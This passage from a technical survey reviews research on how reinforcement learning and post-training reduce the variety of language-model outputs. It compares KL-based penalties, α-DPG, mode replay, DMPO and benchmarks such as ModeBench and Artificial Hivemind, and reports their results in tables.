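| Change in how often the policy is correct | 0.973 | 0.739 |
| Change in the balance between A and B | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Total | 0.991 | 0.769 |

Under either direction, at least 96% of the penalty is for being correct more often, so raising β to protect B would mostly slow learning. The paper also proves that with an imperfect reference model, the optimal policy under either penalty still gets some answers wrong, consistent with the formulas given earlier.

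Its alternative, CoKL, penalizes only KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), the change in the distribution over correct answers. The update raises the probability of correct answers sampled from the reference model and lowers the probability of correct answers sampled from the policy, so the two effects cancel when the two distributions over correct answers match. Without the lowering term, the update becomes supervised training on the reference model's correct answers, as in DPH-F. That loss equals the CoKL penalty minus log Z, so it also rewards the policy for being correct more often.

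In a small simulated task with several known correct actions, CoKL covered more of them in 64 samples than KL or Jensen-Shannon did at similar correctness, about 96%. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on mathematics followed by general chat, to see how much mathematical ability the models kept. A score of 100 in the table means the model kept all the mathematics performance it had before chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty.

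| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers only | 48 | 5 | 4 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

This is a better test of direction than the Bird comparison because it pairs each direction with the same choice of answers. Forward KL preserved much more mathematical ability on the two larger models, whether or not the penalty included incorrect answers. It also generally did not prevent the models from learning to chat. On a similar scale, where 100 is the chat performance of a model trained without a penalty, all the forward KL and CoKL runs scored between 93 and 104.

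The result is evidence against using reverse KL for mathematics, at least when the aim is to keep an existing skill while training on something else. But the mathematics scores are average accuracies, so they show that the models could still solve the problems, but not whether they still knew several ways to solve them.

### When the reward gap is too large for a penalty

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no fixed penalty can guarantee variety. They group two solutions into the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates on the remaining solutions. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods.

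According to the paper's first theorem, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate almost all the probability for a prompt on one strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. This holds with high probability, under assumptions about the learning rate and solution length. The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy across varied problems. Together, the theorems are meant to explain why accuracy sometimes rises for a long time and then suddenly collapses.

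A third theorem covers training with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. Let ΔR be the difference in average reward between the best and second-best strategies. For any share below 100%, the optimal policy puts at least that share of its probability on the best strategy once ΔR/β exceeds some finite threshold.

That value depends on the penalty. If the reference model uses two strategies equally often, the optimal policy uses the better one 99% of the time when ΔR/β reaches about 1.8 under the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence, 4.6 under reverse KL and 49.5 under forward KL. In the earlier example, the reward gap is 0.1 and β is 0.001, so the ratio is 100, which is enough for all three.

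This seems to contradict the earlier result that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a KL penalty in either direction preserves the relative odds of correct answers. The two analyses make different assumptions about what the policy can change. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If training can remove the failed attempts from both, only equally rewarded correct answers remain, and the optimal policy uses the strategies about 53% and 47% of the time. The theorem instead assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed, so the policy can earn more reward only by switching to the better strategy. Real training probably does some of both, and a hard problem on which errors persist is closer to the theorem's case.

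Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model writes short descriptions of four different methods for each problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each description in turn. A balancing term then compares how much more probable each method's correct solutions have become since the start of training. It slows the methods growing fastest and boosts those that lag behind, without opposing growth they all share.

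The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-4B over four attempts per problem.

| | AIME26 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| GRPO with Jensen-Shannon penalty | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.8 | 44.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

The fixed penalties made little consistent difference outside GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Jensen-Shannon did not show the clear advantage over KL that it had in DPH-RL. Giving GRPO the descriptions without the balancing term did not improve results on the three mathematics tests, so the balancing appears to be essential. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead over the best baseline grew to 32.6 points on AIME26 and 28.8 on AIME25. Although each of these problems has a single correct final answer, keeping several methods in use improved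 both average accuracy and coverage.

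## Training a model to keep every correct answer

Many tasks have several correct outputs that a program can check, such as the colorings of a graph or the proofs of a theorem. If the objective is chosen by the number of acceptable answers, these tasks should use a mass-covering divergence, and the experiments partly support this choice. Using forward KL to fit a model to a target made only of correct answers preserves more of those answers than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but makes each attempt less reliable. For the same set of correct answers, the better objective therefore depends on how many attempts a user can check.

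### The filtered target

Suppose a developer wants a model that is always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the reference model. Let Z be the reference model's probability of being correct. The filtered target is

p*(y) = π_ref(y)/Z if y is correct, and 0 if it is not.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time, and a wrong answer 68% of the time. The filtered target gives A 93.75% of the time and B 6.25% of the time, so A is still fifteen times as common as B.

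For any distribution q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p*) + log(1/Z).

The last term is fixed, so the filtered target is the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model. The reward alone can't distinguish it from a policy that always answers A, which also gets a perfect score.

Marc Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in training with a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy G approaches this target, p*, as β shrinks. The forward KL from p* to G falls to zero, and in the example it is already about 0.0001 nats at β = 0.1. But the reverse KL from G to p* is infinite for every positive β, because G always leaves some probability on wrong answers.

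A developer cannot minimize reverse KL to p* directly, because p* gives wrong answers zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite for any policy that is sometimes wrong, whether it is wrong once in a million attempts or half the time.

Forward KL averages only over correct answers, so it stays finite. It splits into two parts:

KL(p*‖π) = −log μ + KL(p*‖π⁺),

where μ is the policy's probability of being correct and π⁺ is its distribution among correct answers. This is usable but lenient. A policy that is wrong half the time and has the right proportions among its correct answers is only 0.69 nats from the target.

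### Why a small β can favor a narrow policy

With right-or-wrong rewards and a reverse KL penalty, training prefers policy π′ to policy π when

μ′ − μ > β [ KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) ].

As β shrinks, so does the right-hand side. Eventually the policy that is correct more often wins, however many correct answers it neglects.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct:

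| | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Filtered target | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| Broad candidate | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7% | 0.07 |
| Narrow candidate | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% | 0.54 |

The distance here is total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The broad candidate is far closer to the target, but it is correct 93% of the time and the narrow one 98%. The reverse KL from the reference model is 0.44 nats for the broad candidate and 1.22 for the narrow one. Dividing the five-point difference in correctness by the difference in KL gives a threshold of about 0.064. The narrow candidate scores higher on the training objective when β is below this threshold.

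Forward KL to the filtered target reverses the ranking, with 0.07 nats for the broad candidate and 0.91 for the narrow one. In the α family, the ranking changes only near α = 0.92.

A policy that could represent any distribution would match G, so the argument matters only when the policy is limited. Dymetman argues that language models are limited in a way that favors narrow policies. A model can produce one correct text every time by learning only the next token at each position, but to reproduce the filtered target, it has to give each option the right probability wherever correct texts diverge. For some checkers, no model that writes token by token can do this. Dymetman calls the resulting collapse a qualitative prediction because the argument doesn't prove that it must happen.

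His test uses a policy small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are correct. The policy cannot represent the filtered target because its last token can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

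Forward KL avoided this collapse, but the policy that minimized forward KL to the filtered target was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference model. This resembles the earlier example of the driver and the tree, in which a policy that cannot represent two good routes separately also assigns probability to the bad routes between them.

Collapse depended on the path of training as well as on limited capacity. When Dymetman made the policy flexible enough to represent the target exactly, training from the reference model with a small β still collapsed to nearly a single sequence. Starting instead from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

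The analysis also shows why one value of β can be hard to interpret across prompts. For the optimal policy to be correct with probability μ,

β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z)/Z) ].

Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating β from that rate and an estimate of Z. For example, a 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and twice that if it is correct half the time.

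### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues fit a policy directly to the filtered target with α-DPG, which applies the α-divergences to the earlier f-DPG method. As in that method, each sampled output receives a pseudo-reward, which is now

R(y) = [ (p*(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1 ] / (1 − α).

The researchers drop the constant 1/(1 − α), and subtract from each pseudo-reward the average of the others for the same prompt.

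Suppose that, partway through training, the policy gives A 90% of the time, B 1% and wrong answers 9%. The policy then produces B less than a sixth as often as the target does. Without the constant or the subtraction, the pseudo-rewards are:

| | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 0.04 | 5.25 | −1 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.50 | −1 |
| α = 0.999 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | −1 |

At α = 0, B receives a much larger reward than A. Near α = 1, all correct answers receive almost the same reward, and α-DPG becomes ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the part of the divergence that depends on correctness grows without limit as α approaches 1, so differences among correct answers become negligible.

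Calculating p* requires Z, which the method estimates from the outputs already sampled for each prompt. It averages π_ref(y)/π(y) over those outputs, counting wrong ones as zero. Estimating Z from four samples per prompt worked about as well as estimating it from 128 samples drawn in advance.

When α is about 0.5 or less, very large pseudo-rewards make training unstable, so the researchers cap them at 10. This weakens the mass-covering property where it is most needed. At α = 0, the cap takes effect when the policy produces a correct answer less than one-eleventh as often as the target does. Below that point, the average update toward the answer shrinks as the policy's probability of producing it falls, whereas true forward KL would keep the update at nearly full strength.

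### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG by using it to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean. They drew about 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection and held back 200 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
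| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
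| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

The GRPO runs use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. GPG and ReMax are other reinforcement learning algorithms that, like GRPO, need no separate model to estimate rewards.

Increasing α from 0.25 to 0.999 raised pass@1 by nearly ten points and lowered pass@256 by seven, which is the trade-off the theory predicts. But the test had only 200 problems, so each is worth half a point. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained at α = 0.25 solved fifteen more problems than the GRPO model, but only four more than the starting model and three more than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. The evidence that a low α preserves coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so better than a KL penalty.

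Which model is best depends on the number of attempts. The model trained with GRPO did much better than the starting model with one attempt, but worse with sixteen. At four attempts, the model trained with α = 0.25 overtook the one trained with a bonus for unlikely proofs. Every model attempted the same theorems, with the same sets of valid proofs, so a developer could not have chosen α by counting valid proofs.

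Since pass@256 doesn't measure how many different proofs of each theorem a model can produce, the researchers also measured the entropy of the premises (the established results that a proof uses) over 256 attempts per problem. The entropy fell from 4.14 in the starting model to 2.60 after GRPO, but only to 3.87 at α = 0.25. This is more direct evidence than pass@256 that the mass-covering end of the family preserved different methods, though it covers only one model and one kind of task, and the measure includes failed proofs.

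### Measuring variety among correct answers

The ModeBench benchmark measures variety among correct answers, using a checker that identifies each answer's solution mode. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built it to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. It has five kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty. The last column gives the average number of solution modes the researchers confirmed per problem in the easiest test set.

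| Task | What makes two correct answers different | Confirmed modes |
|---|---|---|
| Color a graph | A different assignment of colors | 6.3 |
| Countdown: reach a number by arithmetic | A different calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Write a Python function that returns divisors | Different divisors for the test inputs | 229 |
| MathIR: solve an equation by choosing operations | A different series of intermediate equations | 5 |
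| PantryPlan: choose ingredients for a snack | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

Counting the distinct correct answers in a fixed number of samples would be misleading, because a model that is right more often tends to score higher even if its correct answers become less varied. ModeBench instead uses the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes:

D = 1 − Σ q(c)²,

where q(c) is the share of correct answers in mode c. If all correct answers are the same, D is 0. If they are spread evenly over m modes, it is 1 − 1/m. The filtered target in the A and B example has a D of only 0.12, because the reference model already favors A so strongly. Preserving every correct answer in the reference's proportions can therefore leave little visible variety.

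The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL, an algorithm that gives extra weight to successes on prompts the model rarely solves. D fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

Much stronger models can also give answers that vary little. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 harder graph-coloring problems and sampled eight answers to each, all 1,024 answers were correct. But each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average, and 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. With 512 attempts at each of 32 equally hard problems, the average rose to only 1.72 different colorings per problem.

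This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration in GPT-5.6 Sol, since the model wasn't compared with an earlier version. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as solutions were noticeably more varied when hints about how to proceed were removed from the MathIR prompts. For tasks like these, measuring D before and after training gives better evidence about a training method than measuring it only in the finished model.

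### How sampling can cause collapse

If every correct answer earns the same reward, one might expect training to leave their relative frequencies alone. d'Aliberti and colleagues show why it may not, extending earlier work that includes *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. If P is the total probability of being correct, training to increase P raises the score of correct answer c at a rate proportional to

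π(c)(1 − P).

The rate depends on π(c) because training reinforces an answer only when the policy samples it. In the example, A's score initially rises fifteen times as fast as B's. This makes A even more common relative to B, so A receives a larger share of later updates.

The table shows this process starting from the example's initial model, with no KL penalty and all wrong answers treated as a single output.

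| Probability of being correct | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 |
| 90% | 88.6% | 1.4% | 62 to 1 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 204 to 1 |

B becomes rarer than it was at the start, even though it always earns full reward. In the filtered target, its probability would have risen to 6.25%. Once B's probability has fallen to 0.5%, only about 7% of groups of sixteen samples contain it, so it has little chance to recover.

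In this simplified model, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL follow the same average path at different speeds. The model ignores KL penalties and the way a real network shares parameters between answers, so its exact ratios are not predictions for real training runs. But the mechanism could help explain why most runs in the earlier 1-or-2 task settled on one number even though both earned the same reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute collapse to reverse KL, while d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to feedback from sampling. Under forward KL to the filtered target, the score of a correct answer c rises at a rate of p*(c) − π(c), the target's probability of c minus the model's. This rate does not vanish when the model rarely produces c, so forward KL can also counteract the feedback if training can find and use the neglected answer.

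### Replaying one example of each answer

One way to keep training on a neglected answer is to store it. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose mode replay, which adds these steps to an existing algorithm:

1. Sample sixteen answers to a prompt and check them.
2. When a correct answer belongs to a new solution mode, store it, up to sixteen modes per prompt.
3. Update the policy with the usual reinforcement learning loss.
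4. In the same update, choose one prompt that has stored answers and raise the probability of all of them, giving each equal weight.

Re:Dr is the method added to Dr. GRPO, and Re:Max is the method added to MaxRL. Re:Max is unrelated to the ReMax algorithm in the Lean experiment.

The replay loss is the average of −log π(e|x)/|e| over the stored answers, where |e| is the number of tokens in answer e. Leaving out the division by length and treating each mode as a single output, the loss for k stored modes is

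−log P_B + log k + KL(U‖π_B).

Here P_B is the policy's total probability on the stored modes, π_B is its distribution among them, and U gives each of them probability 1/k. The loss therefore resembles forward KL to a uniform target. Once B is stored, replay pushes the policy towards giving A and B equally often, whereas α-DPG would target a ratio of 15 to 1. MARA also targets equal probabilities, but over whole texts, and it can reinforce an answer only after sampling that answer again.

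Replay improved both accuracy and variety in small models. The table shows the average gain over the same algorithm without replay on the easiest level of ModeBench. Pass@8 gains are in percentage points.

| | Re:Dr, pass@8 | Re:Dr, D | Re:Max, pass@8 | Re:Max, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

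Balancing several answers accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers stored just one correct answer per prompt. D was 0.004 with Dr. GRPO, 0.218 with one stored answer, and 0.372 with full replay. Average pass@8 was 44.4%, 70.7%, and 79.6%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from repeating a known correct answer, which gave the model something to learn from when its new samples did not. On the Python task, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 98.5% provided no signal. Training with Dr. GRPO for 50% longer did not close the gap.

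Equal weighting had a clearer effect in a test that changed only the weighting. With equal weighting, eight samples per prompt contained an average of about 0.32 more correct modes than when each mode was replayed as often as the policy had produced it. There was no detectable change in pass@8.

The gains were less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained once on each of four tasks. On graph coloring, Re:Max had a pass@8 of 82%, against 40% for MaxRL, and its answers were much more varied. On PantryPlan, the two were nearly equal in accuracy, and Re:Max was slightly less varied.

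### Replay compared with a KL penalty

Replay depends on what the policy finds during training, while a KL penalty depends on what the reference model already produces. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared them on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using Dr. GRPO with six strengths of penalty. The results for the strongest penalty differ sharply between two tasks:

| | PantryPlan, pass@8 | PantryPlan, D | MathIR, pass@8 | MathIR, D |
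|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 82.5% | 0.931 | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| Re:Dr | 79.7% | 0.557 | 81.6% | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a D of about 0.91, and the penalty preserved it with no loss of accuracy compared with replay. On MathIR, staying close to the starting model kept the policy from learning the task. On graph coloring, every strength of penalty gave a worse combination of accuracy and variety than replay. All three tasks allow several answers, but the better method depended on how good and how varied the starting model already was. The experiments used only one KL direction, so their results can't be used to compare forward and reverse penalties.

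They also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They sampled four correct answers, removed one option from the task, such as a color or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Re:Dr raised the chance of having a usable answer by about 20 percentage points on graph coloring and 10 on PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 on MathIR, where it had preserved almost no variety. Keeping several answers is useful here because a user's requirements can change after the model has answered.

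Replay, which applies a mass-covering loss to stored correct answers, can help even when a task has only one correct answer, as can the forward KL loss in DPH-RL. On six standard mathematics benchmarks, the checker grades only the final result, so each problem has a single mode. Re:Dr had better coverage than Dr. GRPO on all six. On AMC23, for example, pass@32 was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after Re:Dr. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four benchmarks where the researchers tried it, since MaxRL alone had mostly kept its coverage.

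### Matching a target within each group

Both α-DPG and replay need a yes-or-no check. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DPH-RL, propose a method for graded rewards called Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization, or DMPO. For each group of sampled answers, it constructs two distributions:

p_i = exp(r_i/T) / Σ exp(r_j/T)

q_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ exp(ℓ_j)

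Here r_i is an answer's reward, ℓ_i is its average log probability per token, and T controls how strongly the target favors high rewards. DMPO adds the average of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss. The researchers describe this term as an approximation to forward KL, and chose squared error because the forward KL gradient can become extremely large when q_i is near zero.

The approximation is loose. If two answers of 100 tokens have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the policy produces one about 130,000 times as often as the other. But averaging over tokens makes their ratio in q only 1.125, so the imbalance barely affects the loss. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, the method also does not directly reinforce answers missing from the group.

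Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimization problems such as finding a short route through several cities. A huge number of routes may be valid, but only a few are close to the shortest possible, so the number of acceptable answers depends on the standard. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on problems presented as text or images. In the table, "valid" is the percentage of answers that satisfy the rules. "Quality" compares each answer with the result of a conventional solver and counts invalid answers as zero.

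| | Text, valid | Text, quality | Images, valid | Images, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.4 | 40.1 | 55.7 | 38.4 |
| GPG | 88.6 | 32.7 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| GRPO trained on pass@k | – | – | 62.7 | 34.8 |
| DMPO | 85.3 | 43.9 | 61.9 | 43.1 |

DMPO had the best quality in both settings, although other methods produced valid answers more often. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.5% after DMPO training, compared with 42.5% after GRPO and 30.0% before either kind of training. DMPO and GRPO scored almost the same on visual reasoning tasks outside the training set, at 37.1% and 36.8%.

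These results show that the extra loss can lead to better solutions, but Li and colleagues did not count how many different solutions the trained models gave to each problem. The DMPO policy had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, which they interpret as a sign of confident reasoning. Without a measure like D, it is unclear whether the model learned to cover several good solutions or only became better at finding one.

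## Open-ended writing: measured loss of variety and attempts to restore it

Stories, jokes and slogans have no single right answer, so according to the matching proposal, a mass-covering divergence should help most with them. Language models repeat themselves on such tasks, and different models often give similar answers. Researchers have restored much of the lost variety with little measured loss of quality. However, the main methods change the training examples or the reward, not the divergence. Their results support training for variety, but don't show whether a mass-covering divergence is a good way to get it.

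### Measuring variety in free text

ModeBench can count solution modes because a program can tell one graph coloring from another. Nothing comparable exists for stories, so researchers estimate variety in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

The simplest estimates compare wording, for instance by counting distinct words or testing how well a set of answers compresses, so they can miss ideas repeated in different words. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different group from those behind DPH-RL and DMPO) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on real chat prompts. The average number of meaningfully different answers to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the number of meaningfully different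 answers fell while the variety of wording rose.

Measures of wording variety also depend on length, because a longer text reuses more common words. Choosing training examples by such a measure can therefore favor short ones. *Diverse, not Short* corrects this bias by controlling length when selecting preference data.

Other estimates compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings. The usual score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, which is zero when their vectors point in the same direction. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their vectors are fairly close even when they say different things about it. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, note that the score can also underestimate variety when each answer already covers several viewpoints. They also split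 answers into separate claims and calculate the share of claims that don't duplicate another.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Zhang, Diddee and co-authors introduced in 2025, counts functionally distinct answers. It treats two answers as the same if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, and uses a classifier trained on human judgments to decide. The original classifier could read only 512 tokens, too few for many stories, so Li and colleagues trained a version that reads 8,192.

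This count comes closest to what a user would value, but it depends on what the judge regards as a difference. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model recommends the same wallet maker twice for different reasons. They call the two answers meaningfully distinct, but a shopper who wanted a second store would disagree. The count also ignores proportions. Ten answers split five and five between two kinds have a count of two, and so do ten split nine and one, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first set and 0.47 bits for the second.

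Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. In MARA's test on open-ended questions, the number of distinct answers rose while embedding diversity fell. None of these measures distinguishes new ideas from nonsense, so a diversity score means little without a quality score.

### Which stage of training reduces variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which RLHF substantially reduced the linguistic diversity of a model's outputs. An early and widely cited one, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and co-authors, 2023), also distinguishes per-input diversity, which is variety among answers to the same prompt, from across-input diversity, which is variety among answers to different prompts. A model that writes every poem in rhyming couplets may have low across-input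 diversity even if its poems about any one subject differ. Diversity collapse here means a loss of per-input diversity.

Supervised training, like preference training, can reduce variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through three training pipelines, using 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. The stage at which variety fell depended on the training data. The Think pipeline lost most of its semantic diversity in its first stage, supervised training on written-out reasoning from other models.

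This complicates the matching proposal, because supervised fine-tuning minimizes a mass-covering loss, the forward KL to its examples. That loss covers only what the examples contain, so if they are all alike, the model that fits them best will lack variety too.

The same stage, supervised fine-tuning, also brought most of the gain in quality. In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the Think model's stories beat the base model's 96.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 98.0% after DPO and 97.3% at the end of training. Later stages had little room to improve on this measure. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also finds that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style in fiction.

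### Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the broadest measurement of repetition on open-ended prompts. They started with 37,426 short English requests from the WildChat collection, which users had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o sorted these into 26,070 requests with many valid answers and 8,817 with essentially one, discarding the rest. The open-ended set, called Infinity-Chat, covers 17 kinds of request. Creative writing accounts for 58% of it and brainstorming for 15%, and some requests fall into more than one category.

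The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, using a temperature of 1 and excluding only tokens outside the top 90% of probability. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. In the full results, which include many smaller models, the figure was about 70%. A GPT-4o version from November 2024 exceeded 0.8 on 87 of the 100 prompts, while Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, did so on only 20. The study did not measure the quality of these answers, so the small model's greater variety does not show that it writes better.

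Randomly paired answers from the whole pool had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not a fair baseline because those answers mostly respond to different prompts. The study has no matched set of human answers, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from the prompt.

They also tried min-p sampling, which allows a much higher temperature by excluding tokens that are very unlikely compared with the most likely one. At a temperature of 2, extreme repetition became less common, but 61% of the similarities still exceeded 0.8, so changing the sampling method did not restore wide variety.

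Different models also converged on the same ideas. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers in the pool came from about eight models on average. Asking several models the same question is therefore a less reliable source of variety than it seems.

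The result most relevant to the matching proposal compares prompts by how open-ended they were. Three people judged each of the 100 prompts, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended. The judges also estimated how many reasonable answers each prompt had, and about 35% of the estimates were "more than 20", while 19% were "fewer than 3". Jiang and colleagues classed a prompt as highly open-ended if any of its three judges chose "more than 20", and compared the answers of 42 models. Average similarity was 0.800 on the highly open-ended prompts and 0.837 on the rest.

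One would expect a larger gap if models adjusted their variety to the number of acceptable answers. In a separate test with 42 models and 30 prompts, rewording the prompt had about as much effect, lowering average similarity from 0.821 among answers to the same wording to 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase.

The comparison is coarse, however. People often disagreed about the number of answers, and a prompt with estimates of "fewer than 3", "more than 20" and "more than 20" counts as highly open-ended. The remaining prompts could still have up to 20 acceptable answers, so the study did not compare open-ended prompts with single-answer ones. It also does not show what caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues tested only models that already follow instructions, and list shared training data, alignment and synthetic text as possible causes. The next section covers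 West and Potts's comparison with base models, which gives more direct evidence about the role of alignment.

### Newer models

*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured more recent models in October 2026. It used NoveltyBench's definition of a distinct answer, but a language model sorted the answers into classes. Each of its 1,000 prompts asks for one suggestion from a category with several plausible options. The table shows results for ten samples at a temperature of 1, with no stored information about the user.

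| | Distinct answers in ten | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 3.67 | 1.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.56 | 1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 0.76 |

Even the most varied model gave fewer than four different suggestions in ten attempts, only about one more than Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. These numbers are low given that the researchers kept a prompt only if five answers from a test model had an entropy above 1.4 bits, which requires at least three distinct answers. The results may not carry over to stories, though, because the prompts ask for suggestions on many topics.

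Connecting a model to a system that remembers a user's preferences can narrow its answers further. When Tan and colleagues tested five such systems, the number of distinct answers fell by 25% on average, and for about a third of the prompts, all ten answers were functionally the same. No choice of training divergence would directly prevent this loss, because the loss comes from what the system adds to the prompt.

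### Giving unusual stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed DPO so that the model learns more from good stories that differ from the rest. Their data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. In each training pair, the preferred story had more votes than the rejected one.

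The new loss for a pair is the DPO loss multiplied by δ_w, the deviation of the preferred story. A story's deviation is its average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues subtract the smallest deviation from each one, then scale the results so that they sum to the number of stories. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 therefore get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Pairs in which one of the two most typical stories is preferred contribute nothing to the loss, though those two stories can still appear as rejected examples in other pairs.

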